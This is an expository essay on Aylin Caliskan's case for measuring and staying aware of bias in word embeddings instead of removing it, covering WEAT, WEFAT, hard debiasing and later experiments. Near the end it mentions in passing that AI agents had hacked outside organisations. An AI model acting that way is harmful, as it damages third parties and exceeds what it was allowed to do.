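# Aylin Caliskan's case for awareness of bias over removing it from learned representations

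## Two 2016 studies of bias in word embeddings

Aylin Caliskan, a computer scientist and associate professor at the University of Washington Information School, studies how artificial intelligence systems absorb human biases from their training data. In 2016, Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan showed that a program trained on ordinary web text reproduces associations that psychologists find in people. They argued that designers should control how a system acts on these associations instead of deleting them from what it has learned.

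The argument was partly a reply to Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), who had posted a method for removing gender stereotypes from language software in July of that year, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. In late August, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) followed with *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which introduced a way of measuring such biases against those documented in human psychology. In a blog post between the two dates, Bryson (2016) conceded that Bolukbasi's team had posted first, but said that team was "more interested in fixing" the bias, while Bryson and the two coauthors wanted to give people measurements they could use to change their own culture deliberately.

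### Words as vectors

Both teams worked with word embeddings, a kind of representation, which is the set of numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. A word embedding gives every word a vector, a list of typically 300 numbers. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the vectors until words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Doctor" and "physician" end up close together only because similar words surround them in the text. By 2016 researchers were using ready-made embeddings in tasks from web search to parsing CVs.

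The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

A toy embedding with three numbers per word makes the later steps easy to follow. Let she = (1, 0, 0), he = (−1, 0, 0), nurse = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and engineer = (−0.6, 0, 0.8). All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is their dot product u · v. Nurse has a cosine of 0.6 with she and −0.6 with he, while engineer has −0.6 with she and 0.6 with he. The first number in this toy represents only gender, whereas in real embeddings gender is spread over many of the 300 numbers.

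The difference between two word vectors can also represent how the words are related. In the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, man minus woman roughly equals king minus queen, so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" with "homemaker", which gave their paper its title.

### From reaction times to cosines

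Caliskan's team used the Implicit Association Test (IAT) as its psychological benchmark. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced the test in *Measuring individual differences in implicit cognition* (1998). A participant sorts words by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flower names share a key with pleasant words and insect names share the other with unpleasant words; in another round, the pairings swap. People respond faster when they associate the categories that share a key, so the test measures association by the difference in speed. It thus detects associations that people may not report or may not know they have.

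Caliskan and colleagues built an analogue for embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), with cosine similarity in place of reaction time. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y (flowers and insects, say), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant words). Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

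With she as the only word in A and he as the only word in B, nurse scores 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2, and engineer scores −1.2. The effect size then compares the two target sets:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

To test for statistical significance, the team split the pooled target words into two equal groups in every possible way and computed how often a split produced a larger difference than the original grouping did.

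They ran the test on GloVe, an embedding that other researchers had trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. Using an off-the-shelf embedding showed what real applications were likely to contain and left the team fewer choices to make. The team took the word lists from the psychological studies but dropped some names that were too rare in the web text. The version that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) published in *Science* the following April covers ten tests, five of which appear below.

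| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male terms, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

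All ten results were in the expected direction. Two of the remaining tests used names from a field experiment on hiring. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had sent nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the candidate's name, and employers were 50% more likely to offer interviews to candidates with European American names. In GloVe, those names were also closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

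The table's human and GloVe figures for careers and families are on different scales, so they do not show that GloVe is more than twice as biased as people. As Caliskan and colleagues put it, the "subjects" in WEAT "are words, not people". The human figure is a difference in response times divided by the spread of those times, while the WEAT figure is a difference in cosines divided by the spread across a few dozen words. The WEAT figure also cannot exceed 2, because its standard deviation covers both target sets together, so a wide gap between the sets increases the denominator as well as the numerator.

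The effect size can easily reach its maximum when the word sets are small. If "nurse" is the only word in X and "engineer" the only word in Y, the toy example gives 2.4 / 1.2 = 2. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that with one target word on each side the effect size is always 2 or −2, no matter how small the underlying difference. They also showed how much the result can depend on the choice of attribute words. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, objected that the test treats each word's score as a single raw observation when it is already an average. In their simulations, data with no bias easily produced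 similar results.

These criticisms are reasons not to rely on any single effect size, including 1.81, but they weaken the overall finding less. Caliskan's team used at least six words in every target set and took the lists from studies that other people had designed, so they had little room to pick words that suited them. They also got significant results on every test with a second embedding, trained by a different method on Google News. In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) replaced cosines with the probability that a text generator continues a prompt with a given word. They found all ten associations again in GPT-2 and in two versions of the larger Mistral-7B.

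### Associations that track facts

Some associations in text are also accurate. To study these, Caliskan's team devised the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which takes a single set of target words, such as occupations, together with a real statistic for each, such as the percentage of its workers who are women. The score for each word is the WEAT association score divided by the spread of that word's own cosines:

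[mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B

A linear regression then tests whether the scores predict the statistic. The team used 2015 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and reduced job titles to single words ("chemical engineer" became "engineer") because GloVe has no vectors for phrases. For 50 occupations, the correlation between the score and women's share of the workforce was 0.90. For first names given to both women and men, the correlation between the score and the share of people with that name who were women in the 1990 census was 0.84.

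The word vectors that place "nurse" near "she" therefore also give a fairly good estimate of the share of nurses who are women. But the correlation shows only that the scores rise with the percentages, and it would be just as high if the embedding exaggerated every gender gap by the same factor. There is some evidence of exaggeration. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that one common training method left most words, on average, about as gendered as the training text made them, but amplified the association for stereotyped words such as "nurse".

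### Hard debiasing, step by step

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted words like "nurse" to be equally distant from "he" and "she", without disturbing words that have a gender by definition or the many associations unrelated to gender. They worked on an embedding trained on Google News articles with word2vec, a family of training methods. Their main procedure, hard debiasing, has four steps.

They began by finding the gender direction, the line in the embedding along which pairs such as "he" and "she" differ. A single pair is unreliable, since "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. They therefore took the differences between the words in ten pairs, including she and he, woman and man, daughter and son, and Mary and John, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most. That direction, which accounted for most of the variation, is written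 g when scaled to length 1. The toy example has only one pair, and g = (1, 0, 0).

Bolukbasi and colleagues next chose which words to treat as gender-neutral. Because it was quicker to list the exceptions, they searched dictionary definitions for terms such as "female" and "brother", pruned the results by hand and kept 218 gender-specific words. A classifier trained on that list then extended it to 6,449 of the embedding's three million entries, and the team treated the rest as neutral. The list includes "queen", "king" and "waitress", which therefore keep their gender, but not "nurse". The team called the choice partly subjective and said that it should ideally suit the application. In doubtful cases, such as clothing, they treated words as neutral.

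Neutralising removes the gender component from each neutral word w and restores the vector to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

For nurse, w · g is 0.6. Subtracting (0.6, 0, 0) leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and dividing by the length, 0.8, gives (0, 1, 0). Its cosine with she and with he is now 0, so its gender score falls from 1.2 to 0. Engineer becomes (0, 0, 1) and also scores 0. The cosine between nurse and engineer changes from −0.36 to 0, because it came entirely from their opposite gender components. Bolukbasi and colleagues called gender-based associations between gender-neutral words indirect bias. In their example, "receptionist" lay much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball".

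Equalising deals with pairs that differ in more than gender. Add two more invented vectors to the toy, grandmother = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and grandfather = (−0.8, 0, 0.6). The neutralised nurse has a cosine of 0.6 with grandmother and 0 with grandfather, so a gendered association has survived outside the gender direction. The remedy is to give both words the same non-gender part and set them symmetrically on either side of it. Let μ be the average of the pair and ν = μ − (μ · g) g the part of that average with no gender in it. With a single gender direction, the formula comes to:

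new vectors = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

The word on the female side gets the plus sign. In the example, ν = (0, 0.3, 0.3), so the new vectors are about (0.91, 0.3, 0.3) and (−0.91, 0.3, 0.3). Nurse now has a cosine of 0.3 with each. The pair she and he was already symmetrical, so it does not change.

Equalising has a cost that Bolukbasi and colleagues pointed out themselves. One can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it, and an equalised embedding loses that distinction. They offered a softer variant, which looks for one linear transformation T of the whole embedding that minimises

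‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖²

The columns of W are all the word vectors, and the columns of N are the neutral ones. The first term penalises changes in the similarities between words, and the second penalises any gender component that remains in the neutral words. They set λ, which balances the two terms, to 0.2. With a very large λ, the result approaches full neutralising.

Ethayarajh and colleagues later showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, subtracting the projection is equivalent to training on text in which the two words of each defining pair are interchangeable. The original method does not meet these conditions, because it scales the vectors to length 1 beforehand and uses only the principal component of the pair differences. The equivalence also covers only the pairs that define the direction, so a word made neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be closer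 to "policeman" or "policewoman". Later experiments looked for remaining bias of this kind.

### Ratings, benchmarks and the authors' caveats

To test hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate 150 word pairs analogous to "she" and "he", and asked ten crowd workers in the United States to judge each pair. Before debiasing, a majority of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs, such as sewing and carpentry, or nurse and surgeon. Afterwards, they did so in 6%. The number of pairs that workers found appropriate stayed about the same. When asked "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the program answered "nurse" before debiasing and "physician" after. The soft variant removed less of the bias.

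Part of that drop follows from the algebra. The program searches for pairs of words whose difference points along "she" minus "he". After hard debiasing, no two neutral words differ in that direction, so "nurse" and "surgeon" could not have come up again. All nine pairs that workers still judged stereotypical contain a word from the gender-specific list, such as "hostess" (paired with "bartender") or "diva" (with "superstar"). The ratings confirm that the method does what its formulas specify, but they are weaker evidence about stereotypes elsewhere in the embedding.

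Analogies are a questionable way to measure bias. The standard method of solving them excludes words already in the question, so the program cannot answer "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor." In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argued that problems in how researchers implemented and used analogies had exaggerated some biases and perhaps hidden others, though they did not dispute that embeddings contain human biases.

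The results on usefulness were steadier. Two standard benchmarks measure how closely the similarity between word vectors matches human judgements, and a third consists of analogy puzzles. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Benchmark | Original embedding | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (RG) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Word similarity (WS) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
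| Analogy puzzles | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

The test scores hardly changed, and neither did those for the full vocabulary of three million entries. However, the tests measure general word knowledge, not whether an embedding still contains facts about gender.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ended their paper by considering two objections to their own project. One was that embeddings merely reflect society, so people should "debias society rather than word embeddings". They answered that less biased software could help society in a small way, and that machine learning should at least not amplify the problem. They gave the example of a hypothetical search for a computer science student. If two web pages differ only in the names John and Mary, an embedding that places John nearer to programming could lower Mary's page in the results and make women in the field harder to find.

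The other objection was that the bias might be useful in some applications. They wrote that placing "computer programmer" closer to *he* than to *she* "could capture useful statistics", and that one could use the original embedding in such special cases. They still recommended that developers "err on the side of neutrality" as much as possible, given the risk of amplifying stereotypes. WEFAT measures the kind of statistics they had in mind. After neutralising and equalising, an occupation word is equally close to both members of every equalised pair, so its WEFAT score against those pairs is zero, whatever share of the occupation's workers are women.

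## What Caliskan has argued, from the 2016 draft to 2026

Caliskan, then publishing as Caliskan-Islam, objected to debiasing in the first draft of her team's study, partly because it removes statistical facts of this kind. The draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), makes the case against debiasing in a section called "Awareness is better than blindness", which the published version omits. Caliskan has since returned to the argument several times, with varying firmness.

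### The argument in the draft

In machine learning, "bias" can mean any prior information, which a system needs to act intelligently. Caliskan and her coauthors adopted this neutral sense and kept the word "prejudice" for biases that do harm. An embedding learns the link between flowers and pleasant words in the same way as the link between European American names and pleasant words. Only someone who knows the society can tell which is a prejudice, so they concluded that no algorithm could eliminate prejudice by itself.

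One difficulty with removing bias was the range of biases involved. Bolukbasi's team had dealt with gender stereotypes, but Caliskan's team had found "the entire spectrum of human biases reflected in language" and doubted that anyone could list them all. They summed this up in the slogan "bias is meaning".

Ideas of prejudice also change over time and differ between cultures, which makes it hard to specify what an algorithm should remove. Caliskan and her colleagues gave the example of mental illness, which people stigmatise more than physical illness, and they had found a matching pattern in word embeddings. They asked, "Is this a prejudice? Who determines whether it should be corrected?" In the result they later published, words such as "hopeless" and "depressed" lay closer to words for temporary things, while "influenza" and "cancer" lay closer to words for permanent ones, with an effect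 size of 1.38. The vectors don't show whether this pattern comes from stigma, a medical belief or the way people write about moods.

The authors' remaining reason was that an association can harm one task and serve another. They wrote that "eliminating bias is eliminating information; eliminating prejudice takes more thought." An association between engineering and men is harmful in a system that rates job applicants, but a researcher needs it to infer from old job advertisements whether more men or women held a post. In college admissions, people can decide how far fairness should override predictive accuracy, as they do with affirmative action, but the authors saw no sense in deciding this without a context.

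Bolukbasi and colleagues had already accepted that some applications might need the original embedding, so the two teams disagreed mainly about the default. Bolukbasi's team would neutralise unless there was a reason not to, while Caliskan's would keep the information and control its use.

To explain why, Caliskan's team divided an AI system's work into perception and action. They argued that debiasing changes what the system perceives and gives it "an incomplete understanding of the world", whereas the harm comes from how it acts. They called debiasing "fairness through blindness" and granted that it "has its place", but warned that prejudice can return through proxies, meaning other features that correlate with group membership. They gave the example of a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. With the embedding they had tested, the program would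 score a sentence containing a European American name higher than the same sentence with an African American one. Withholding names from the program would not be enough, because other words also carry traces of racial prejudice.

The objections about proxies and lost information conflict, because if a program can still work out gender from the remaining associations, debiasing has not destroyed that information. Both can be partly true, since a method may remove enough information to spoil a simple measure such as WEFAT but leave enough for a more powerful program to find. Only experiments can show how much of each happens.

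Caliskan and her coauthors wrote that debiased representations would be hard to adapt as ideas of fairness evolve. This argument is weaker than they made it, because hard debiasing is a calculation on a finished embedding, and a developer who keeps the original can revise the list of neutral words and run it again. Someone also has to choose the content of a rule about decisions.

In July 2016, before the draft appeared, Bryson had asked who should make such choices. Bryson wrote that languages have mostly changed without planning, though academics, editors, publishers and bodies such as the Académie française have also steered them. If software generated language with meanings that came from no human culture, technology companies might set the norms, and people might absorb them without noticing. Bryson allowed that the change could be for the better, but asked who would choose it and whether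 the law would regulate it. This concern is a better argument for working at the decision level than the fact that norms vary, because outsiders can read and dispute a written rule more easily than an altered set of word vectors.

### What the authors proposed instead

Caliskan and her co-authors modeled the alternative on human psychology. They cited a 2016 laboratory study in which people's IAT results did not predict how well they cooperated. People can also learn an explicit rule from a single exposure, for example that prejudice is bad, or that gender no longer determines who stays at home. Children absorb prejudice from language but are also taught such rules. Caliskan and her co-authors thought the same associations could do more harm in a system that learns only from the statistics of text, because it gets no such instruction. They suggested that AI might need an equivalent of explicit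 memory and deliberate action, which developers could train or program to avoid expressing prejudice.

The comparison with people is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the résumé experiment that Caliskan and her coauthors also relied on, employers favoured European American names even though they could have followed a rule against discrimination.

Narayanan announced the draft in *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that "mitigating prejudice should be a separate component of an AI system". A comment from a reader, Harald Korneliussen, helps explain why it would have to be separate. He pointed out that a text ranting about the association between men and programming would probably strengthen that association in a word embedding. The words would have appeared together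 once more, so an explicit rule has to reach the system by some route other than extra training text.

The draft has few specifics on how to build such a component. The authors admitted that their approach "doesn't lend itself to a straightforward algorithmic formulation" and called for long-term research with cognitive scientists and ethicists. In the meantime, they suggested that developers train on text with as little prejudice as possible, using WEAT to help find it, and consider systems that combine machine learning with explicit instructions. Choosing less prejudiced text also changes what a model represents and may remove facts about an unequal world, so the authors evidently did not object to every intervention before the decision.

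They also worried that, because developers often switch off learning once a product is in use, an imperfect procedure can stay in place for a long time without anyone re-examining it. If outsiders can inspect the algorithm and its results, they can monitor and correct its errors. Caliskan later centred her policy proposals on this idea.

### Three senses of awareness

The heading "Awareness is better than blindness" refers to awareness in the AI system. The system keeps what it has learned about social groups, and something else governs how it acts on that knowledge.

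Caliskan has more often applied the word "awareness" to people. In December 2016, she told the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference, that people have to be aware of bias in life, and that awareness of bias in machines requires transparency and ways to measure it. She said some people suggested debiasing models by finding the dimension of bias and removing it, but she asked whether the model would still be useful and whether one could still recover statistical facts about the world. She advised keeping a human in the loop and changing things "at the structural level".

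People can be aware of a bias that a system doesn't represent, or unaware of one that it does. For example, a company could publish a full account of the biases in its training text and then release an embedding without the gender direction. Another could release the original embedding without telling anyone what it contains.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave the word a technical sense in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), where they proposed a condition on decisions. A decision rule M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and for every two people x and y it must satisfy:

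D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how different two people are for the task, and D measures how different their chances are. People who are similar by d must therefore have similar chances. Whoever defines d may need to consider group membership, since the same qualification can indicate different things in different groups.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues credited Dwork's team with inspiring their phrase "fairness through blindness". They added in a footnote that they used it "slightly differently" and were making a different argument, but did not explain the difference there. Elsewhere in the draft, they contrasted their subject, the often unconscious effects of language as a whole, with the particular decision tasks that Dwork's team and others had studied.

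### Whether debiasing harms meaning

Narayanan argued in the post that because "bias is meaning", debiasing "necessarily harms meaning". Hal Daumé III, a specialist in natural language processing, questioned this in the comments. He accepted that gender correlates with "doctor" and "nurse" but could not see it as part of what either word means. If the authors were defining meaning broadly enough to include such correlations, he argued, then "bias is meaning" was true by definition, and they could not claim to have shown it.

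Bryson conceded that it was perhaps "going too far to say that all bias is meaning", but defended the broad definition, in which the meaning of a term is "exactly the expectations you have for its use". Another commenter, "conjugateprior", cited the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that nobody can cleanly separate what belongs to a language from what its speakers believe about the world.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had relied on this kind of separation between meaning and correlation when they put "waitress" but not "nurse" on their list of gender-specific words. If Daumé is right, their method can in principle remove only a correlation and leave meaning unchanged. On Quine's view, any such list is a matter of judgement, as Bolukbasi's team partly admitted, though the judgement may still be sensible.

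Bryson's definition supports only part of Narayanan's inference. If meaning consists of all the expectations people have about a word, then changing any association changes meaning, but the change need not be harmful. The meaning of "nurse" would change if people stopped expecting nurses to be women, and few would call that damage, so anyone who claims a change is harmful has to name a task it makes worse.

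The example of old job advertisements does this without any theory of meaning, because the task needs the associations that neutralising removes. The claim is that neutralising loses information, and Daumé had granted the correlation behind it. This claim is also narrower, because it predicts worse performance only on tasks that use gender statistics, which fits the nearly unchanged scores of debiased embeddings on general benchmarks. Narayanan came closer to this version in November, telling MIT Technology Review (2016) that one should think of the biases "not as a bug but a feature", and that it depended on the application.

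### The *Science* version

The version published in *Science* in April 2017 omitted the criticism of debiasing. Caliskan and colleagues now called their work "complementary" to that of Bolukbasi's team because their own had concentrated on demonstrating biases. Their one remaining reservation was that an algebraic formulation of bias "may not be possible for all types of bias". The supplement contains methods, word lists and further results but no argument against debiasing.

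Caliskan and her coauthors also toned down other claims. In the title, they dropped "necessarily" and changed "human biases" to "human-like biases". They also stopped equating bias with meaning, and wrote instead that the contexts in which words occur capture "much of what we mean by meaning".

They also redefined prejudice. In the draft they defined it as harmful bias, so an embedding could contain it. In *Science* they called harmful biases "stereotyped" and used "prejudiced" only for actions based on them. Their terms thus still distinguished perception from action, though they had stopped arguing for that distinction.

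For systems such as résumé screeners, they recommended "the explicit characterization of acceptable behavior". One way to do this was to impose mathematical conditions of non-discrimination on decisions, for which they cited Dwork's team. That suggestion is in tension with Narayanan's blog post of the previous August, which had warned against "formulating ethics as just another technical constraint in a learning system". Another way was to build modular systems, in which developers keep statistical learning in a separate component and add explicit rules of conduct. The authors also urged caution about using components trained without human supervision in any decision-making system.

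### The 2021 policy report

The *Science* paper did not retract the earlier argument, and four years later Caliskan made it again on her own. In Brookings' *Detecting and mitigating bias in natural language processing* (2021), written for policymakers, she called word embedding debiasing "not a feasible solution" because it "removes essential context about the world". She did not repeat the draft's concession that debiasing has its place.

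Some of Caliskan's reasons against removing bias were new. In languages with grammatical gender, embeddings mix the signals for a noun's grammatical gender with those for social gender, so removing one could damage the other. Embeddings probably also contain undiscovered properties, which a developer could delete unknowingly. She added that removing all known associations with social groups would stop embeddings from representing the world accurately or functioning as intended.

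She gave no measurements for these claims. The last one concerns a much more drastic operation than hard debiasing, which targets only one kind of association. The point about grammatical gender is more specific and easier to test, but it does not apply to English embeddings like theirs.

Caliskan wanted "fairness during decision-making in downstream applications", the programs that use the embeddings. Her opening example was a recruiting tool that Amazon had trained on ten years of résumés. Because most of the successful examples came from men, the tool learned to mark down résumés containing words associated with women, and Amazon abandoned it. The case supports her emphasis on decisions because the tool learned from Amazon's own hiring history as well as from general language, so neutral word vectors alone might not have removed its bias.

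Caliskan proposed that a diverse group of human experts work alongside AI systems to expose and handle biases. She argued that companies and agencies should have to pass third-party fairness checks before using AI in decisions. She also called for audits of what language software produces, standards for training data, access for researchers and regulation of consequential uses. She introduced part of this list as "other recommendations to debias NLP" (natural language processing), so she still aimed to reduce bias but rejected a particular technique for doing it.

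Caliskan argued that companies could not be left to regulate themselves, because fairness has many definitions and a system that meets one may discriminate in another setting. A developer could also use technical tricks to pass a fairness test while still discriminating against minorities. This is a reason for independent audits, but it is also a weakness of decision-level fairness, which depends on tests that a company cannot easily game.

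### Generative AI

Separating perception from action suits a hiring system better than a translator. In 2016, Google Translate turned the Turkish sentences "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire", whose pronoun has no gender, into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Caliskan's team tried all 50 of their occupation words and got "he" for most and "she" for about a quarter. The word vectors' gender associations predicted the pronoun almost perfectly. ChatGPT translated the doctor and nurse sentences the same way in 2023. In translation, the biased sentence is itself the harm, and there is no later decision about a person that a fairness rule could govern. A developer could still add a rule about output, such as requiring the program to offer both pronouns, but would need to foresee when it would apply.

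By October 2023, Caliskan's position had become more flexible. She told Rafai (2023), in *Interview with Aylin Caliskan*, that developers should evaluate their data sets and models and "then try to mitigate bias at the model level". She said such measures might balance the representation of social groups, though this was "not trivial". Fairness rules for outputs or decisions could also help, she said, but someone had to work out which rule suited which setting. She thought generative AI needed "representational interventions for the model" because it shows its bias directly in its output.

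She used that phrase when speaking of representational harms, which concern how a system portrays groups of people, and went on to say that groups "should be balanced". She may have meant the portrayal rather than the numbers inside the model. The interview shows that she accepted changes to models, which goes beyond what she recommended in 2021, but it does not show that she had come to favour removing a gender direction.

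Her written overview from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics*, was also milder than the Brookings report. In it, Caliskan wrote that attempts to address bias in word embeddings would have limited effect until researchers better understood how it appears. She and her colleagues had found that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words in an embedding's vocabulary were more associated with men than with women. Words associated with men clustered around subjects such as engineering, sports and violence, while those associated with women included sexual content, appearance and kitchen terms. Hard debiasing would neutralise most such words along the gender direction, but the clusters could remain.

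In *What Are We Building, and Why?* (Hendrix, December 2023), Caliskan said that technical solutions "by themselves are not sufficient" and that regulation and public awareness had to accompany them. She asked for stronger checks before release and said that no fix would be permanent, because these systems evolve along with society. She also pointed out that only a few companies know what people use general-purpose AI for, which makes its harms difficult to assess. This is a problem for the approach she and her coauthors set out in 2016, that "remedies must be tailored to applications", because outsiders cannot tailor a remedy to a use they do not know about. Her comments in UW News' *Q&A* (2026), after AI agents had hacked outside organisations, were about security, but she again warned of consequences that developers do not foresee.

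## Experiments that change what a model represents

Caliskan claims that prejudice persists through proxies after debiasing, and that debiasing removes some of a model's knowledge of the world. Researchers have tested both claims on word embeddings. Others have since altered what larger language models represent about race and gender, and measured how the models' answers changed.

### Gender that survives hard debiasing

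Hard debiasing leaves most similarities between neutral words roughly unchanged, so a stereotype can persist in them. If we add hairdresser = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) to the toy embedding, neutralising removes the 0.6 and rescales the rest to (0, 0.8, 0.6). Nurse, now (0, 1, 0), has a cosine of 0.8 with hairdresser and 0 with engineer. Each of the three words is now as close to "she" as to "he", but nurse is still much closer to hairdresser, the other occupation that people associate with women, than to engineer.

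In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much this happens in real embeddings. They compared the embedding from Bolukbasi's team before and after hard debiasing, leaving out words that have a gender by definition. They also tested GN-GloVe, which Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had trained to concentrate gender information in the last number of each vector so that a developer can discard it.

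Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards "she" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "he". They used a standard algorithm to split the words' vectors into two clusters by closeness, without any information about gender, and checked how well the clusters matched the original leanings. In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and had it predict the leanings of the other 4,000. Random guessing would score about 50% on either test.

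| Test | Original embedding | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classification | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

They also repeated three WEAT tests, using first names because debiasing had dealt with words such as "girl" and "brother". Men's names were still closer to careers, mathematics and science, and women's names to family and the arts. However, the science result was only just significant after hard debiasing (p = 0.047).

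The clustering result probably overstates how much stereotype remains. The most gendered words included "bra" and "breastfeeding" on the female side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the male side, and an algorithm could separate many of these by subject alone. Debiasing shouldn't make "breastfeeding" as similar to "training camp" as to "mums". Gonen and Goldberg's test on professions is less open to this objection. They counted the male-leaning words among each profession's nearest neighbours, and this count correlated with the profession's original gender score at 0.747 before hard debiasing and 0.606 after.

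The clustering, classification and profession tests all use the original embedding to label words as male or female. Someone with only the debiased vectors would not know which cluster was which. But a résumé classifier can get its labels from an employer's past decisions. Gonen and Goldberg warned that such a classifier could learn to favour men from stereotypical cues without any direct information about gender, although they did not build one. They concluded that existing methods mostly hide bias. Unlike Caliskan, they wanted better methods of removing it, and thought changing the training was the right approach.

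Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tried removing more than one direction from GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings. Like Bolukbasi's team, they took the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" and ranked directions by how much the differences varied along them. The top direction accounted for about 48% of the variation, the top five for nearly 80% and the top ten for over 93%.

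Removing only the top direction brought the average gender component of neutral words close to zero. WEAT scores fell more slowly as more directions were removed, and sometimes rose again. The words also moved further from their original positions and kept fewer of their nearest neighbours. Kresin and colleagues described this as a trade-off between reducing bias and preserving meaning. Part of this trade-off follows from the algebra, because the directions are at right angles and each removal can only move a word further from where it started. The loss of neighbours is better evidence of damage, but they did not test whether the embeddings became worse at any task.

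### What hard debiasing takes away

One loss needs no experiment. Let f and m be the female and male words of an equalised pair. After equalising, f = ν + cg and m = ν − cg, where ν is the part they share and c is a positive number. For any neutralised occupation w:

cos(w, f) − cos(w, m) = w · (ν + cg) − w · (ν − cg) = 2c(w · g) = 0

The last step holds because neutralising has made w · g zero. If a WEFAT test uses several equalised pairs as its gendered words, every neutralised occupation therefore scores exactly zero. Caliskan's team had found a correlation of 0.90 between WEFAT scores and women's share of each occupation. After debiasing, the scores are all the same, so there is no correlation to calculate and nobody can use them to estimate that share.

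This, together with the nearly unchanged benchmark results that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported, supports the narrower version of Caliskan's claim, which concerns tasks that use gender statistics. Hard debiasing destroys one convenient source of facts about gender, but there is little sign that it damages the rest of the embedding.

Even the facts about gender may be partly recoverable. The derivation covers only equalised pairs, and Gonen and Goldberg found gendered associations with names. Their neighbour counts offer another way to recover these facts. If the correlations of 0.606 and 0.90 applied to the same occupations and the same measure of original bias, the neighbour counts would have to correlate with the gender make-up of the workforce at between 0.2 and 0.89. This is only an illustration, because the real figures come from different embeddings and different lists of occupations,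 and Gonen and Goldberg did not compare neighbours with labour statistics.

Caliskan's objections about proxies and lost information are therefore each partly right. Hard debiasing removes some information, since the classifier's error rate rose from 1.75% to 11.12%. But a researcher studying old job advertisements could still train a classifier on words of known gender and recover much of what the simple score no longer shows. A hiring program could do the same unintentionally. Hard debiasing thus hides bias from the simplest test an auditor might run, but leaves most of the information that a trained program could exploit. This is a stronger argument for awareness (people knowing what a system has learned) than the argument about lost meaning.

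Caliskan has since studied the link between bias and usefulness in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), she, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues ran 26 WEAT-style association tests on 131 versions of CLIP, using images, text or both, and correlated the results with performance on 35 image tasks. If models learn bias along with useful knowledge, better models should show stronger associations.

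Better models showed the usual human associations more strongly for flowers and insects and for musical instruments and weapons, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. The results for groups of people were much less consistent. For race, the only significant positive correlation was 0.35, in tests that used images alone. For gender, two of the correlations were negative (−0.51 and −0.27), which means that better models associated men more strongly with pleasant things, contrary to the usual human pattern. Most results for age were not significant. The paper's conclusion that bias often accompanies performance thus depends heavily on tests that have nothing to do with people. The team also did not remove any associations, so they could not show that removing them would make a model worse.

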